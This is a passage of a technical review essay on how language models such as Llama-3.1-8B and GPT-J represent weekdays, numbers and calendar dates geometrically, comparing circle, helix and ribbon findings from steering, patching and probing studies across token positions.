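They then steered the model by moving the activation from one day's centroid to another's in 50 small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line through the middle of the loop. Along the curve, probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words unrelated to weekdays became more likely than any single day. By one measure, the outputs strayed further from the curve of normal outputs on the straight path (0.93) than on the curved one (0.34). When they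 searched for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve, the activations they found also bent around the loop.

These results are good evidence that the curved path is the better way to steer, but weaker evidence that the ring is continuous. Both curves are interpolated between seven measured points, and their agreement does not show that the model ever produces an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday without intervention. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the outputs in their tasks are the concepts themselves, so the outputs directly display the geometry. Four layers from the end, an activation at the final token is already close to a list of scores for the days. Changing those scores gradually changes the probabilities gradually, whatever the model does with weekdays elsewhere.

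Gupta and colleagues steered the activation at the day token in layer 2 and observed the effect at the end of the sentence. In most of these tests they avoided arithmetic prompts, which force the model to name a day and could make the days look more separate than they are. The names of the seven days together receive 0.739 of the probability at the end of an arithmetic prompt, but only 0.021 at the end of sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train."

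They fitted a curve σ through the seven centroids at the day token and changed the activation a to

a + σ(u) − c

where c is the centroid of the day in the sentence and u goes once around the ring. This keeps whatever is specific to the sentence and changes only the position on the ring. Equal steps had very unequal effects. Near each day the model's output hardly changed, and between two days it changed quickly, so that a full turn produced seven steps. The steps also appeared on the arithmetic prompts. On those same prompts, a turn around the ring at the final colon in layer 28 gave smooth change, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

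The two experiments differ in both token and layer, and nobody can fully separate these in arithmetic prompts, because steering has no effect on the colon at layer 2 or on "Monday" at layer 28. But Gupta and colleagues also followed the effect of a single change at layer 2 through the rest of the network, and the contrast between days and the gaps between them sharpened every few layers. This suggests that the number of layers between the change and the output matters most. Each layer moves an activation that lies between two days a little closer to one of them.

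They also measured sensitivity more directly, using the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation. The norm of this matrix indicates how strongly small changes at layer 2, in any direction, affect layer 28. Earlier work had found that activations from real text tend to lie where small changes have little effect, so low sensitivity may indicate an activation that occurs naturally. In Llama, sensitivity was low in seven regions, one at each day, that extended outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The paper takes its title from this pattern.

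The spokes look more striking in the picture than in the numbers. Llama was 3.71 times as sensitive to changes along the ring at points between the days as at the days themselves, Mistral 6.68 times and GPT-2 XL 1.34 times. For changes in all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. We would expect a large effect along the ring if later layers must select one day, because the day changes in that direction. The stronger claim that each day sits in its own stable region rests on a 12% difference in Llama and has no support in GPT-2 XL.

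Another worry is that the seven steps come from the vocabulary, which contains seven names of days. When Gupta and colleagues removed these names from the output, the effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. They also found the pattern in random sets of unrelated tokens.

### What could lie between Monday and Tuesday

If the gaps in the ring mean something, some text should produce activations there, and phrases that specify a time of day are one candidate. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and read the activation at "Monday" in layer 30. The early version lay slightly towards Sunday and the late version slightly towards Tuesday, and they took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

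Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with clock times, in prompts of the form "It was [time] on Monday." The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, though neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring worked like a clock, a time late in the evening should be almost halfway to the next day. Weather phrases, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The activation at "Monday" does contain the time, but nearly all of that information lies in a direction perpendicular to the ring.

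They then tested whether the small shifts matter, using prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in the direction that separates "early" from "late", with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is fairly strong evidence that, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, most of the information about time of day lies outside the ring's plane. The original observation was accurate, but a plot of that plane could not show this.

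Gupta and colleagues also searched web text for activations that fall in the gaps between days. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens that end in the name of a day and took the last token's activation at layer 28. Plotted together, these activations look like a cloud. Those for the same day scatter by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so many points do fall between days. The researchers then replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removes any shift that the preceding text causes for all days alike, but would preserve a rotation of the ring, which doesn't change the average. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the cloud separated into seven clusters, which shows that the context had shifted the entire ring without rotating it.

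This is a useful warning about reading positions off a plot, and it would apply to other shapes too. It is limited as a test of continuity because every excerpt ends in a token that names exactly one of seven days, and it is hard to see why the model would represent that token as something between two days.

### Uncertainty, and the problem of the full stop

Uncertainty between two days is a better candidate, since a model that can't tell whether a flight leaves on Monday or Tuesday might well place the departure between them. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," varying the pair of days, their order and how strongly the sentence favours one day. They read the activation at the full stop in layer 28.

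As the sentence became more evenly balanced between the two days, the activation moved towards the centre but stayed close to one of the two days' spokes. For evenly balanced prompts, its average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than for prompts that named one day with certainty, while its angle from the nearest spoke barely changed. The points formed two clusters. If the model had stored an equal mixture of the two days' vectors, they would have gathered on the straight line between those vectors, at an angle halfway between the two. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same result.

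This result seems to conflict with the map by position. In web text, the ring has almost disappeared at the tokens after the day, but here it appears at a full stop, clearly enough to show two clusters.

They had to read a later token, because "Monday" cannot draw on the later "Tuesday", and "Tuesday" names one of the days. There is a ring to read because these short sentences are only about when an event takes place, whereas the web excerpts continue in all sorts of ways. The full stops also come only a few tokens after the second day, and they may collect information about the sentence they end, as Gurnee and Tegmark supposed for headlines.

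The sizes are harder to compare. For days two apart, the activations at the full stop lie at 0.56 of the radius of the reference ring when the prompt is certain and 0.43 when it is balanced. Both figures look much larger than a tenth, but the paper does not specify at which token Gupta and colleagues fitted the reference ring. If they fitted it at the full stop, its radius could be small too.

The two findings can therefore both be true, but the uncertainty test is weaker evidence about the ring at the day token than it first appears. It measures the information that attention has carried to the full stop. If an attention head takes most of its input from one of the two days, the result will be two clusters, however the model arranges the days at their own tokens. The model also doesn't have to predict a day at the full stop. A prompt that stops at "her flight leaves on" would test the same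 idea at a token where the model does have to predict one.

The evidence is also weakest for neighbouring days, whose clusters were too close together to separate cleanly. These pairs matter most because the gaps in the ring lie between neighbouring days, since the path along the ring from Monday to Wednesday passes through Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues treat the circular arrangement as real, but they qualify their conclusion. They acknowledge that the names of days contribute substantially to the pattern of steps, that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and that the high sensitivity between days could depend on how they interpolated the ring. They also note that weekdays are an especially likely case of separate states because they take exactly seven values, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. On the present evidence, seven separate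 states arranged in a circle describe the day token of Llama-3.1-8B better than a continuous ring does. The smooth behaviour at the final token is consistent with this description, because it concerns how the last few layers divide probability among answers.

### Whether Llama calculates with the circle

A model could use even seven separate points on a circle for arithmetic, adding two days by rotating two sevenths of a turn. Small transformers trained only on modular addition do something like this. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does the same for weekdays, months and hours in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026).

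They first located the calculation by patching whole activations between prompts with different days and durations. When they took the final token's activation in layer 15 from "two days after Monday" and inserted it into "five days after Thursday", the model answered "Saturday", which is Thursday plus two, 81% of the time. So the duration had reached the final token by that layer, but the day had not. Patching the day token stopped having an effect after layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, patching the final token carried over the complete answer. The model apparently moves the duration to the final token first, then the day, and combines them there.

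To look inside these activations, Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces that hold a single quantity. If the columns of R span the subspace, h is the activation in the current prompt and h′ the one from another prompt, the patched activation is

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

The patch replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained R so that the patch changes the answer as if only the starting day, or only the duration, had changed. Just before layer 18's MLP, eight dimensions were enough to change either input, with a success rate above 98% on weekdays. Just after that MLP, patching could no longer cleanly change one input at a time, but it could change the answer. So layer 18's MLP does a large part of the calculation at the final token.

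They looked for the circle with the circular probe that Engels and colleagues introduced. At the day token, they found it throughout the layers. At the final token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the day and the duration. Not finding one earlier is by itself weak evidence that it was absent, because the probe would miss a circle outside the first five principal components.

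The stronger evidence comes from exchanging activations with addition prompts. August is the eighth month, so if the model treats "six months after August" as 6 + 8, it should at some point represent 14. Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant subspace from such month prompts into unrelated addition prompts. In more than 60% of cases the model printed the sum, 14 in this example, or sometimes the sum plus 100, and it never printed a month. The patches also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. In the other direction, a patch from "6+8=" into a month prompt should produce "February", and such patches succeeded at least 40% of the time for all three concepts.

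When the model answered months prompts such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, patching still revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The addition relies on features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 7 or 12 as the week and the year do. The same features appear in the number helices of the next section. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on ordinary sums and could use them to steer answers about days and months, though they had to make the features ten times as strong as normal. They traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, and they include almost all the neurons that matter for days, months and hours.

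The errors also suggest that December is an end point for this model, although it lies next to January on the circle. The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the answer wrapped around into the next year, even though going from November to March is no harder on a circle than going from January to May. For weekdays, the figures were 95% and 65%. Larger sums are harder in general, which accounts for part of the difference, but even for sums between one and two full cycles, accuracy was 68% for months and 88% for weekdays.

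Weekdays fit this account less well than months do. The days have no universal numbering, and Feucht and colleagues could not determine which one the model uses. Patching worked best with Monday as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0, and they have no good explanation for this. The addition neurons do affect the answers about weekdays, so the model very probably uses them, but the exact sum it computes is uncertain.

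This is compatible with the result of Engels and colleagues, who changed the answer by moving a day around its circle, because the two results concern different tokens. At "Monday", later layers use the position on the circle to identify the day in the question. At the final token, the model adds two numbers without visibly using the circle. Both can hold in one model, although Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and the slightly older Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B. It also follows that the ring in layer 28, which Wurgaft and colleagues steered smoothly, forms only after the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February, so the circle may still have a role in that last conversion.

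## Number helices at the operands and at the equals sign

Llama-3.1-8B does weekday arithmetic with features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and it also uses them for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had already described their role in addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They examined the tokens of the two numbers and the equals sign, where the model must produce the sum, so their results show how one kind of structure changes between positions in the same prompt.

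"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests three models on all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b between 0 and 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models treat each of these numbers as one token, so in "37+25=" the concept tokens are "37" and "25", and the final token is "=". Most of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, a 2021 model, because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

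### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the activations of the numbers 0 to 360 after GPT-J's first layer. Below 100, the first principal component grew roughly in proportion to the number. At 100 it jumped, which suggests the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves, showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they included the number 361, so they treat this analysis as preliminary.

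A wave of period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it tracks the last digit, and a wave of period 2 tracks whether the number is even. They added a period of 100, partly because it was strong in the transform and partly because we count in base ten. They then modelled the activation at the token of a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

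where the matrix C gives each of the nine terms a direction in activation space. A line with one circle would make an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase, on which the angle repeats with every turn while the height keeps rising. Here four circles share one line.

To find C at a given layer, they recorded the activations at a's token, reduced them to 100 dimensions with PCA, and used linear regression to reproduce them from the nine terms. Such a regression always fits something, so they then tested whether the model can add using the fitted point alone. Suppose the model is working on "14+25=". They replace the activation at "14" with helix(37) and measure how much the score of "62" rises. For comparison, they also inserted the whole activation recorded at "37", its first nine principal components, and a polynomial fit with terms up to a⁹. The table gives the largest average rise at any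 layer, for addition and five other tasks:

| Task | Whole activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered about 86% of the effect of the whole activation, more than PCA did with the same number of dimensions. It also beat PCA on numbers that the regression had not seen, but it had no effect when fitted to the numbers in shuffled order. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing all of it. The fit also worked at b's token, and in Pythia and Llama.

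PCA did better than the helix on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0. For integer division, a polynomial with no periodic terms did as well as the helix. The solution to x − a = 0 is a itself, so the model has nothing to calculate, but the helix still recovers only about two thirds of the effect. The activation at a number's token evidently contains more information about the number than its place on the helix, and some tasks use that extra information.

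### Adding by turning

On a circle of period 10, each unit takes up 36 degrees. The number 37 is at 37 × 36 = 1,332 degrees, which is three full turns plus 252 degrees. The number 25 is at 900 degrees, or two full turns plus 180. Together the angles make 252 + 180 = 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the angle of the digit 2. The last digit of 62 comes out without any carrying. The other circles work in the same way:

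| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Angle of the sum | What it tells us about 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | Its last two digits are 62 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers that learn modular addition. The circle of period 100 is not enough by itself, because 61 and 63 are only 3.6 degrees from 62 on it, so a small error would give the wrong answer. On the circle of period 2, both are half a turn from 62. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's number activations was also too imprecise, despite an R² of 0.997. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding positions along this line, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums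 below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

Only the linear term can distinguish 62 from 162, because the periods of all four circles divide 100. This probably explains why patches from month prompts sometimes produced 114 instead of 14 in experiments by Feucht and colleagues, who suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place in these prompts because calendar questions never require it.

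A model can't add the angles directly, because its activations contain their cosines and sines. It would need something like the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 252 and 180 degrees, the cosines are −0.31 and −1, and the sines are −0.95 and 0. The angle-addition identities give 0.31 and 0.95, the cosine and sine of 72 degrees. Each product has one factor from a and one from b, so the model must first bring both helices to one token.

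### From the numbers to the equals sign

Kantamneni and Tegmark followed the helices from token to token in GPT-J (28 layers, numbered from 0). At the operand tokens "37" and "25", the fitted helix is much more effective after the first layer than in the embeddings. The causal mask prevents "37" from attending to "25", so the activations at "37" cannot contain the sum. The token "25" can attend to "37", but the helix they fitted there is for the number 25.

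Attention then copies both helices to "=". Of the model's 448 attention heads, 20 account for about 84% of the effect of patching all of them at that token. Eleven of these 20, including nine in layers 9 to 14, attend to the two numbers and copy their helices to "=". The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 read the two helices there and write a helix for a + b. Four more heads in layers 15 to 18 may help create this new helix. In layers 19 to 27, the MLPs, along with five late heads, mostly read the new helix and raise the score of the answer.

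At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the activation at "=" better than 27 principal components did. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the outputs fit this helix increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later parts of the model. After MLP 18, the fit gets worse and more of the effect goes straight to the output, as one would expect from layers that convert a finished sum into a token. The account also extends to single neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with sums of waves in a, b and a + b, and held the other neurons at their averages. Accuracy was about 75% of what the true inputs gave.

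GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with number helices. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly ten too low and 27.9% are exactly ten too high. An error of ten is a full turn on the circle of period 10, so the last digit stays correct. Answers that were ten too low were no more common on problems that require carrying, which is evidence against a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suspect that the errors arise when the model converts the sum into a token.

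"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not identify the step where GPT-J multiplies cosines and sines. The paper infers this step from what MLPs 14 to 18 read and write. In Llama, the helix for a + b recovers less of the effect at "=" than in the other two models, though the helix at the operands works well. The paper says Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, possibly because its MLPs have a different design.

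Later work on Llama supports the division of labour between tokens. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least communication between tokens that a model needs to do arithmetic. Up to the middle of Llama-3-8B, they replaced each token's activation with its average over problems that have the same token in the same position. The activation at "37" could then reflect how the model generally processes 37, but nothing about the other numbers. After that, they let the final token attend to the others for only two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that it normally gets right. It therefore doesn't need to calculate a partial sum at the second number for these problems, even though that token can normally attend to the first.

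Under the same restrictions, the model did less well on other problems, keeping 85.4% of its correct answers on two-number sums, 71.0% on products and only 31.2% on problems of the form A − B + C. Mamidanna and colleagues still conclude from their experiments as a whole that this route is sufficient and necessary for high accuracy. For sums, their results are a better reason to study "=" than the fact that the final token can attend to every token before it.

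In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read the answer from Llama-3-8B's activations at each layer and token position. The probes were highly accurate only at the final token, from layer 16 onwards.

An analyst who studied only the operand tokens would therefore correctly conclude that the model places numbers on a helix from the first layers and that later layers use the helix for addition, but would find no sum and no evidence of turning. The patching results at "37" would look much the same if the model used the helix only to identify the number and then looked up the answer in a table, a possibility that the weekday circle results also left open.

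Reading activations only at "=" would have revealed the helix for the sum and the layers that build it. It would also have suggested that GPT-J's number geometry arises about a third of the way through the network, although the operand tokens have it from the first layer. In layers 14 to 18, the activation at "=" contains helices for a, b and a + b together. Without data from the operand tokens, it would be hard to recognise that the helices for a and b are copied from them.

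### A bag of heuristics at the same token

Nikankin and colleagues gave a different account of the same stage of the calculation. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models on all four basic arithmetic operations, and patched single neurons at the final token to find which ones affected the answer. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct answers.

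They then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to an even operand or to an operand within some range. For "226 − 68 =", many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, until it is the highest. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one simple rule of this kind. On problems to which a rule applied, switching off all the neurons for that rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 points. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm, and that Fourier features are only part of it.

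Much of the evidence for heuristics is also what we would expect if the neurons were responding to a helix, so it conflicts with the Clock account less than it seems to. For example, a neuron that responds to the circle of period 2 in the helix for a + b would be active for every even sum. The procedure would classify it as a heuristic for even results, and switching it off would mainly affect even sums. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 is harder to explain this way, although the linear term and the longest wave together might produce such a range.

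The two accounts disagree about whether the neurons work together in an organised way. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent rules, but Feucht and colleagues could divide the 28 addition neurons of Llama-3.1-8B into groups by period. Each neuron writes a vector in the plane of its group's circle, with a length that depends on its activity. For "four hours after 18:00", the vectors in each group add up to one that points towards the angle of 22. A neuron that looks like a heuristic on its own is therefore helping its group calculate an angle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons of period 2, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as the Clock account predicts. When they switched off all the neurons in that layer's MLP except the 28, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%.

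These neurons may also supply the missing multiplication. In Llama, each MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. For calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from the starting value and the other from the duration, as the trigonometric identities require. In plain addition, the task the identities were meant to explain, both readings depend on both numbers, so the evidence is less clear.

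The best current description of addition in this model seems to be a set of simple neurons that together implement a clock. That description doesn't extend to arithmetic in general. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, and nobody has shown a clock for division. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also seeks to connect the algorithmic and heuristic views, and gives a layer-by-layer account of addition in LLaMA-3-8B. It is also unclear how far the model uses the same neurons when a problem is written in other ways. The calendar results show some sharing between symbols and words, and Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) investigate the question for symbols, text and code in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*

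### Testing the shapes at the equals sign

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. They read five layers in each model, always at the final "=", as it added and multiplied numbers up to 99, and used only problems it answered correctly. For 108 quantities, such as the operands, their digits and the carries, they asked whether a linear method could find the quantity, what shape its values formed, whether the shape belonged to that quantity, and whether the output depended on it.

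The quantities were easy to find. Before any adjustment of the activations, 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity passed the first test. But most pairs of quantities shared directions more than expected by chance, so one quantity could pass because of its overlap with another.

To choose a shape, they compared six candidates with a smooth curve that has no periodic part. They measured how probable the activations were under each one, which penalises needless flexibility. The usual winner was a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value. If v is the value, s the same value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω = 2π/T for a period T, the ribbon combines the terms

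s, cos ωv, sin ωv, s cos ωv, s sin ωv

The ribbon had the strongest support in 1,208 of 1,457 cases. A torus, which combines two circles of different periods, had the strongest support in 230, and the plain helix in only 2. All 338 of the clearest results were ribbons or tori. These results don't refute Kantamneni and Tegmark's earlier helix, which has four periods, because the plain helix tested here had only one. Their helix includes a torus with periods 5 and 10. The ribbon's changing radius is new, and Kumar and colleagues also call their result a refinement.

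To test whether a shape belonged to a quantity itself or was inherited from related ones, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions that encode the related quantities, such as a and b when the quantity was a + b, and fitted the shape again. If the shape's advantage over the smooth curve grew, they counted it as the quantity's own, and otherwise as inherited. Only 253 of 1,330 shapes (19%) counted as the quantity's own. For the sum in addition, on which the Clock account depends, the figure was 3 of 10, and none of the 10 passed all four tests. These results don't rule out a separate helix for the sum. The quantities overlap so much at "=" that removing the directions for a and b can also remove some that belong to the sum, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

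They tested causal use by replacing part of the activation at "=" with its average. Doing this to all the directions they had found for a quantity lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average. Doing it only to the directions that the shape occupies, at most five, lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. Shapes that belonged to their quantity were no more likely to affect the output than inherited ones. For the main quantities in addition, replacing the shape's directions changed accuracy by the following number of points:

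| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Middle layer (14 or 16) | Later layer (20 or 24) | Last layer read (24 or 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | −1.2 | −12.5 | −39.0 | −9.7 | −4.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.5 | −1.8 | −16.0 | −9.3 | −9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −12.8 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

The effect in GPT-J peaks at the layer where, according to the Clock account, the model finishes copying the operands and starts constructing the sum. Number geometry could still matter as early as layer 4, despite the small effects there, because the intervention leaves the tokens "37" and "25" untouched and attention can still copy their helices to "=" several layers later. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patches at the operands show that the model depends on the geometry there.

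The method also removes directions without moving the activation along the shape, so it can show that the output depends on the plane of a circle, but not that the order of the values around the circle matters. Kumar and colleagues say their results describe the position where the model reads out the answer, and leave the operand tokens and the routes between tokens to other studies. Their design doesn't identify the neurons, Fourier components or attention connections that produce a shape. They name Fourier features and neuron heuristics as two possible sources of the same geometry, so their results don't settle the dispute between the two accounts.

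## Calendar dates, times and durations compared at three positions

The weekday and number studies used different methods at different tokens, so the shapes they found are hard to compare across positions. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) applied one method at three positions in the same prompts in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. In a typical prompt, Alice was born on 16 May, Bob on 10 March and Charles on 29 June, and the text ends with "The oldest is", so the model should answer "Bob".

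The answer is a name, so a circle of dates at the final token can't simply be a circle of possible answers, as a circle of weekdays could be in the weekday experiments.

### Three positions in one prompt

The first read position is the last token of the time expression, here "March". This is the concept token, and attention can bring in "10th", so its activation can contain the full date. The second is the final token of the prompt, "is". The third is the answer token, "Bob", once the model has produced it and received it as input. By then the model has chosen, and the activation at "Bob" serves to predict what follows the name. The model can also look up Bob's birthday again there, so a circle of dates wouldn't show that the model used the dates to choose.

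At all three positions, the label is the date that belongs to the right person. Tiblias and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so this is also the date of the person it named. They wrote five kinds of prompt, each with three people in it:

| Task | One of the three sentences | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January." | Who was first? |
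| Durations | "Neil is starting a workshop on the 11th of January lasting 1 day." | Whose ends first? |
| Notable events | "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope." | Who is the oldest? |
| Frequencies | "Kevin waters the plants every day." | Who does it more often? |
| Times of day | "Lucy naps at 16:15." | Who was last, given the time now? |

Most of the analysis concerns three small instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B. Tiblias and colleagues also tested their base versions and 4-bit quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

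### From a proposed shape to a score

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), unlike PCA, starts from a proposed shape and measures how well the activations fit it. The seven proposed shapes are a line, a semicircle, versions of both with logarithmic spacing, a circle, a circle with discrete steps, and clusters at equal distances from each other.

Each proposal is a rule for how far apart any two labels should be. For dates, the label y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. On a circle of radius 1, the ideal distance between two dates is the length of the straight line that connects them, the chord:

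d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Take 27 December and 6 January. Their labels are 0.989 and 0.014, so δ is 0.975 and 1 − δ is 0.025. The smaller value gives a distance of about 0.16, so the circle places the two dates close together. On a semicircle, which doesn't close at New Year, they would be about 2.00 apart, almost the maximum. (The scaling puts 31 December and 1 January at the same point, so the circle is one day short, which hardly matters.)

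SMDS then looks for a matrix W that projects the activations x into three dimensions so that their distances match the ideal ones. The loss adds up the mismatch over all pairs of prompts:

L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

Minimising this directly takes a lot of computation, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate it in two steps. First, they use classical multi-dimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into coordinates, to give each label its ideal position on the shape. Then they use ridge regression to fit W so that it predicts these positions from the activations. SMDS is therefore a linear probe whose targets are points on a chosen shape. With the line, it resembles the probes for years and coordinates, and with the circle, it resembles the probe that Engels and colleagues used for weekdays.

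The score comes from prompts that played no part in fitting W. It starts from a quantity called stress:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Zero stress means all the distances match. The published scores are −log S, so higher is better. A score of 2.5 means the squared errors add up to about 8% of the squared ideal distances.

### Which shapes fit, and where

The following scores are for each model's best layer. They appear to come from the final token, as the plots published with them do. The last column shows what happens when the labels are shuffled, so that there is nothing to find:

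| Task | Best shape | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Circle | 2.50 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 1.00 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 3.12 | 2.81 | 3.39 | 0.51 |
| Notable events | Semicircle | 2.19 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 0.72 |
| Frequencies | Logarithmic line | 3.73 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 0.52 |
| Times of day | Circle (Gemma: semicircle) | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 0.99 |

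The shuffled scores come from a separate run, in which Llama's unshuffled dates scored 1.93, so the gap between shuffled and unshuffled dates is smaller than it appears in the table. The structure is still clearly real for every task except times of day. The best-scoring shapes are mostly the same in the larger Llama models and, for most tasks, in the versions without instruction training.

The prompts for notable events contain no dates, so the model has to recall, for example, when Pius X became Pope, and the recalled dates form the semicircle. The logarithmic lines are less certain because the time intervals in the prompts are themselves spaced logarithmically, from days to weeks to months to years. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that this spacing may have produced the result.

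Tiblias and colleagues find that in early layers the structure is clearest at the time expression. In later layers, it also appears at the final token and the answer token, but the fit is noticeably worse there. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best circle of dates is in layer 3 at the month and in layer 6 at the final token. Later tokens may fit less well because they hold more information about the rest of the text.

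They conclude that language models move entire manifolds from token to token, not just individual vectors. An attention head needs no special mechanism to do this, because it applies the same linear transformation to every vector it copies, and a linear transformation turns a circle into a circle or an ellipse unless it flattens the circle. If a head copies the date from "March" in one prompt and from "July" in another, the copies will usually be arranged much like the originals.

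Times of day are the exception, and they give the most direct comparison between positions. Qwen's activations form a clear circle at the last token of the time, but not at the final token or the answer token of the same prompts. Qwen's score for this task is only 0.07 above its score with shuffled labels. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the two times in the prompt, when Lucy naps and what time it is now, may interfere with each other, or that the final token may not store the time. The circle at the last token of the time also supports reading multi-token expressions at their last token. The models split "16:15" into "16", ":" and "15", so the last token contains only the minutes, and attention must have brought the hour there.

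Tiblias and colleagues also tested two extensions that use more than one coordinate. When they fitted an event's starting date and length together, they found a surface with length along one axis and day of the year along the other. For prompts about where people live, they took activations at the last token of the city's name and compared a flat map with a sphere. The sphere fitted better in all three models (2.29 against 1.93 in Llama). A flat map places cities on either side of the 180th meridian far apart, much as a straight line places December far from January.

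### How far to trust the winner

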